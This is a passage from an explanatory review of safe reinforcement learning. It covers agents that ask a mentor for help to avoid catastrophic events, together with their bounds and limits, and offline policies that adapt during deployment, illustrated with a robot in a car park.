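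To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. Let X be the mentor's expected return in that world, Y the agent's best pessimistic value, and Z a random positive number. The agent asks if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

With Y = 0.3, X = 0.7 and Z drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20% chance of asking. If fast traffic also made stopping worth 0, Y would be 0 and the agent would certainly ask. It therefore asks when the mentor might do much better or when every plan could go as badly as possible, not simply because a state is unfamiliar.

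Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the robot accelerating in a car park. Imagine a world identical to the real one, except that all rewards are zero forever after the event. If this altered world is among the agent's top models, any plan that causes the event immediately has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or asks. Let q be the altered world's initial probability. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the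 mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / q.

If q is 0.001, β = 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 1% requires β = 0.99999. Watching the mentor act beforehand can help by raising the probabilities of both the true world and the altered world. Records of the mentor's behavior could be used for this.

Return bounds for offline methods concern an average over runs, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem limits the probability of a particular event over the agent's whole lifetime. The designer doesn't have to define the event in advance. The theorem also covers a robot that somebody pushes through the door, if the true world model allows for such pushes. However, it doesn't cover events that have already happened or that the mentor causes.

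In the earlier example with a hidden truck, no algorithm could guarantee a crash probability below one half from the data alone. A mentor also overcomes this limit by supplying the missing information, provided the mentor can see the truck and isn't watching through the robot's own camera.

The assumptions are demanding. The true world and the mentor's policy must both be among the models the agent considers, and every real reward must exceed some positive minimum. A program must be able to recognize the event within certain limits on time and memory. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. The results on performance hold only in the long run, so they don't show how many questions the agent will ask before then.

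Cohen and Hutter's algorithm also takes too much computation for most tasks. It plans by going through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a certain length. With γ = 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.01, that length is 44 steps. With three possible actions and ten possible combinations of observation and reward at each step, there are 30⁴⁴, or about 10⁶⁵, sequences. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is practical only with very simple classes of models, and they hope it will inspire approximations. They give proofs but no experiments on realistic tasks.

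*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, an algorithm can avoid both.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result to agents that must also earn reward. Its rule is a form of detection with a fallback. The agent takes its default action if the mentor has already chosen that action in a state close enough to the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.

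The rule works only if nearby states call for similar actions. This condition fails if the robot's sensors can't distinguish a car park with a truck from one without. The agent can also need to ask many questions. The paper's bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10, which is more than one for every two steps. The agent starts with no prior knowledge, and the paper leaves starting from an offline dataset to future work.

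### Adapting during deployment

A robot can also learn about the car park by being there. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues that a fixed policy, however pessimistic, fails to use this information. In its example, one of four doors in a room is unlocked, and a picture shows which one, but the agent may misread an unfamiliar picture. If it does, a fixed policy that picks one door for each picture will keep pushing the same locked door for the whole run.

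Suppose the agent believes that the doors are unlocked with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If these probabilities are accurate, the fixed policy gets out in 40% of runs. A policy that remembers which doors it has tried always gets out, after two attempts on average. Choosing a door at random each time also gets the agent out eventually, but takes four attempts on average.

Ghosh and colleagues generalize from this example. Many environments are consistent with the same dataset, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. It can rule some of them out from what happens during a run, so the best policy generally depends on the history of the run and the current state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems the best fixed policy does far worse than the best adaptive one.

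APE-V trains a group of critics and treats each as a hypothesis about the environment. All critics start a run with equal weight. After each step, the algorithm computes each critic's error, which is the difference between its estimate and the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. It multiplies the critic's weight by exp(−error²), then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If two critics have errors of 0.5 and 2, their weights change from 0.5 each to about 0.98 and 0.02. The policy receives these weights as an extra input and learns to maximize the weighted average of the critics' values.

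In Procgen mazes that weren't in the training data, APE-V succeeded more often than a version that used the critics pessimistically. Its success rate was 31% against 23% with 200 training mazes, and 79% against 75% with 1,000, though the second difference was no larger than the variation between the four seeds. The gains on standard walking tasks were small, and on one Hopper dataset APE-V scored slightly lower than a pessimistic method that also used several critics (98.5 against 101.8). Ghosh and colleagues expected little benefit where the data don't leave several strategies plausible.

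These results support adaptation as a way to act competently, but they don't measure caution, because trying a locked door or a dead end in a maze only wastes time. APE-V also trains its policy and critics only at dataset states, so in the car park both the policy's action and the errors that change the weights would be extrapolated.

Ni and colleagues argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to remember what happens, try uncertain actions and correct its mistakes. A strongly pessimistic method may give an untried action almost no probability, so the policy may never discover that the action is good.

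A blog post on the same proposal, *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, illustrates it with a choice between two options over 100 steps, where the data cover only the first. An adaptive agent can try the second option and return to the first if the rewards are worse. Suppose, for example, that the first option earns 0.5 per step and the second is equally likely to earn 0.9 or 0.1. Always taking the first option earns 50. If ten tries are enough to tell how good the second option is, an agent that tries it and then keeps the better option earns 68 on average. A fixed pessimistic agent never tries the second option, because a penalty equal to the standard deviation of the uncertain reward, 0.4, lowers the second option's estimated reward from 0.5 to 0.1.

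The agent has to act before it knows the answer. Suppose instead that the second option has a 10% chance of causing an immediate crash that loses 50 points and ends the run, and otherwise earns 0.9 per step. Trying it earns 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−50) = 76 on average, so an agent that maximizes average return accepts this risk, even though learning from a crash can't undo it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* makes the same point with an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which.

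Ni and colleagues respond that adaptive policies can still avoid risk and that some pessimism may remain necessary. The blog post acknowledges that trying new actions may be unacceptable in healthcare or finance, and recommends conservative training for policies that won't adapt after deployment. The disagreement over pessimistic methods is therefore partly about what the policy will be used for.

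Removing pessimism also causes values to be overestimated again. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) addresses this with longer simulated runs. The critic's estimate at the end of a longer run is discounted more, which shrinks any error in it. According to the blog post, longer runs improved real performance and lowered the estimated values.

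Longer simulated runs are also more likely to reach places like the car park, which would give the policy some training there. But the method ends a run when its models become too uncertain, so the policy may train least in the places where it most needs to adapt.

Adaptation is safest when the robot can test an action with little loss and then turn back. Ghosh and colleagues describe a driver who tries an unfamiliar side street and returns to the main road if it is blocked. In the car park, the robot could creep forward and watch for traffic. This works only if signs of danger appear early enough for the robot to respond before harm occurs.
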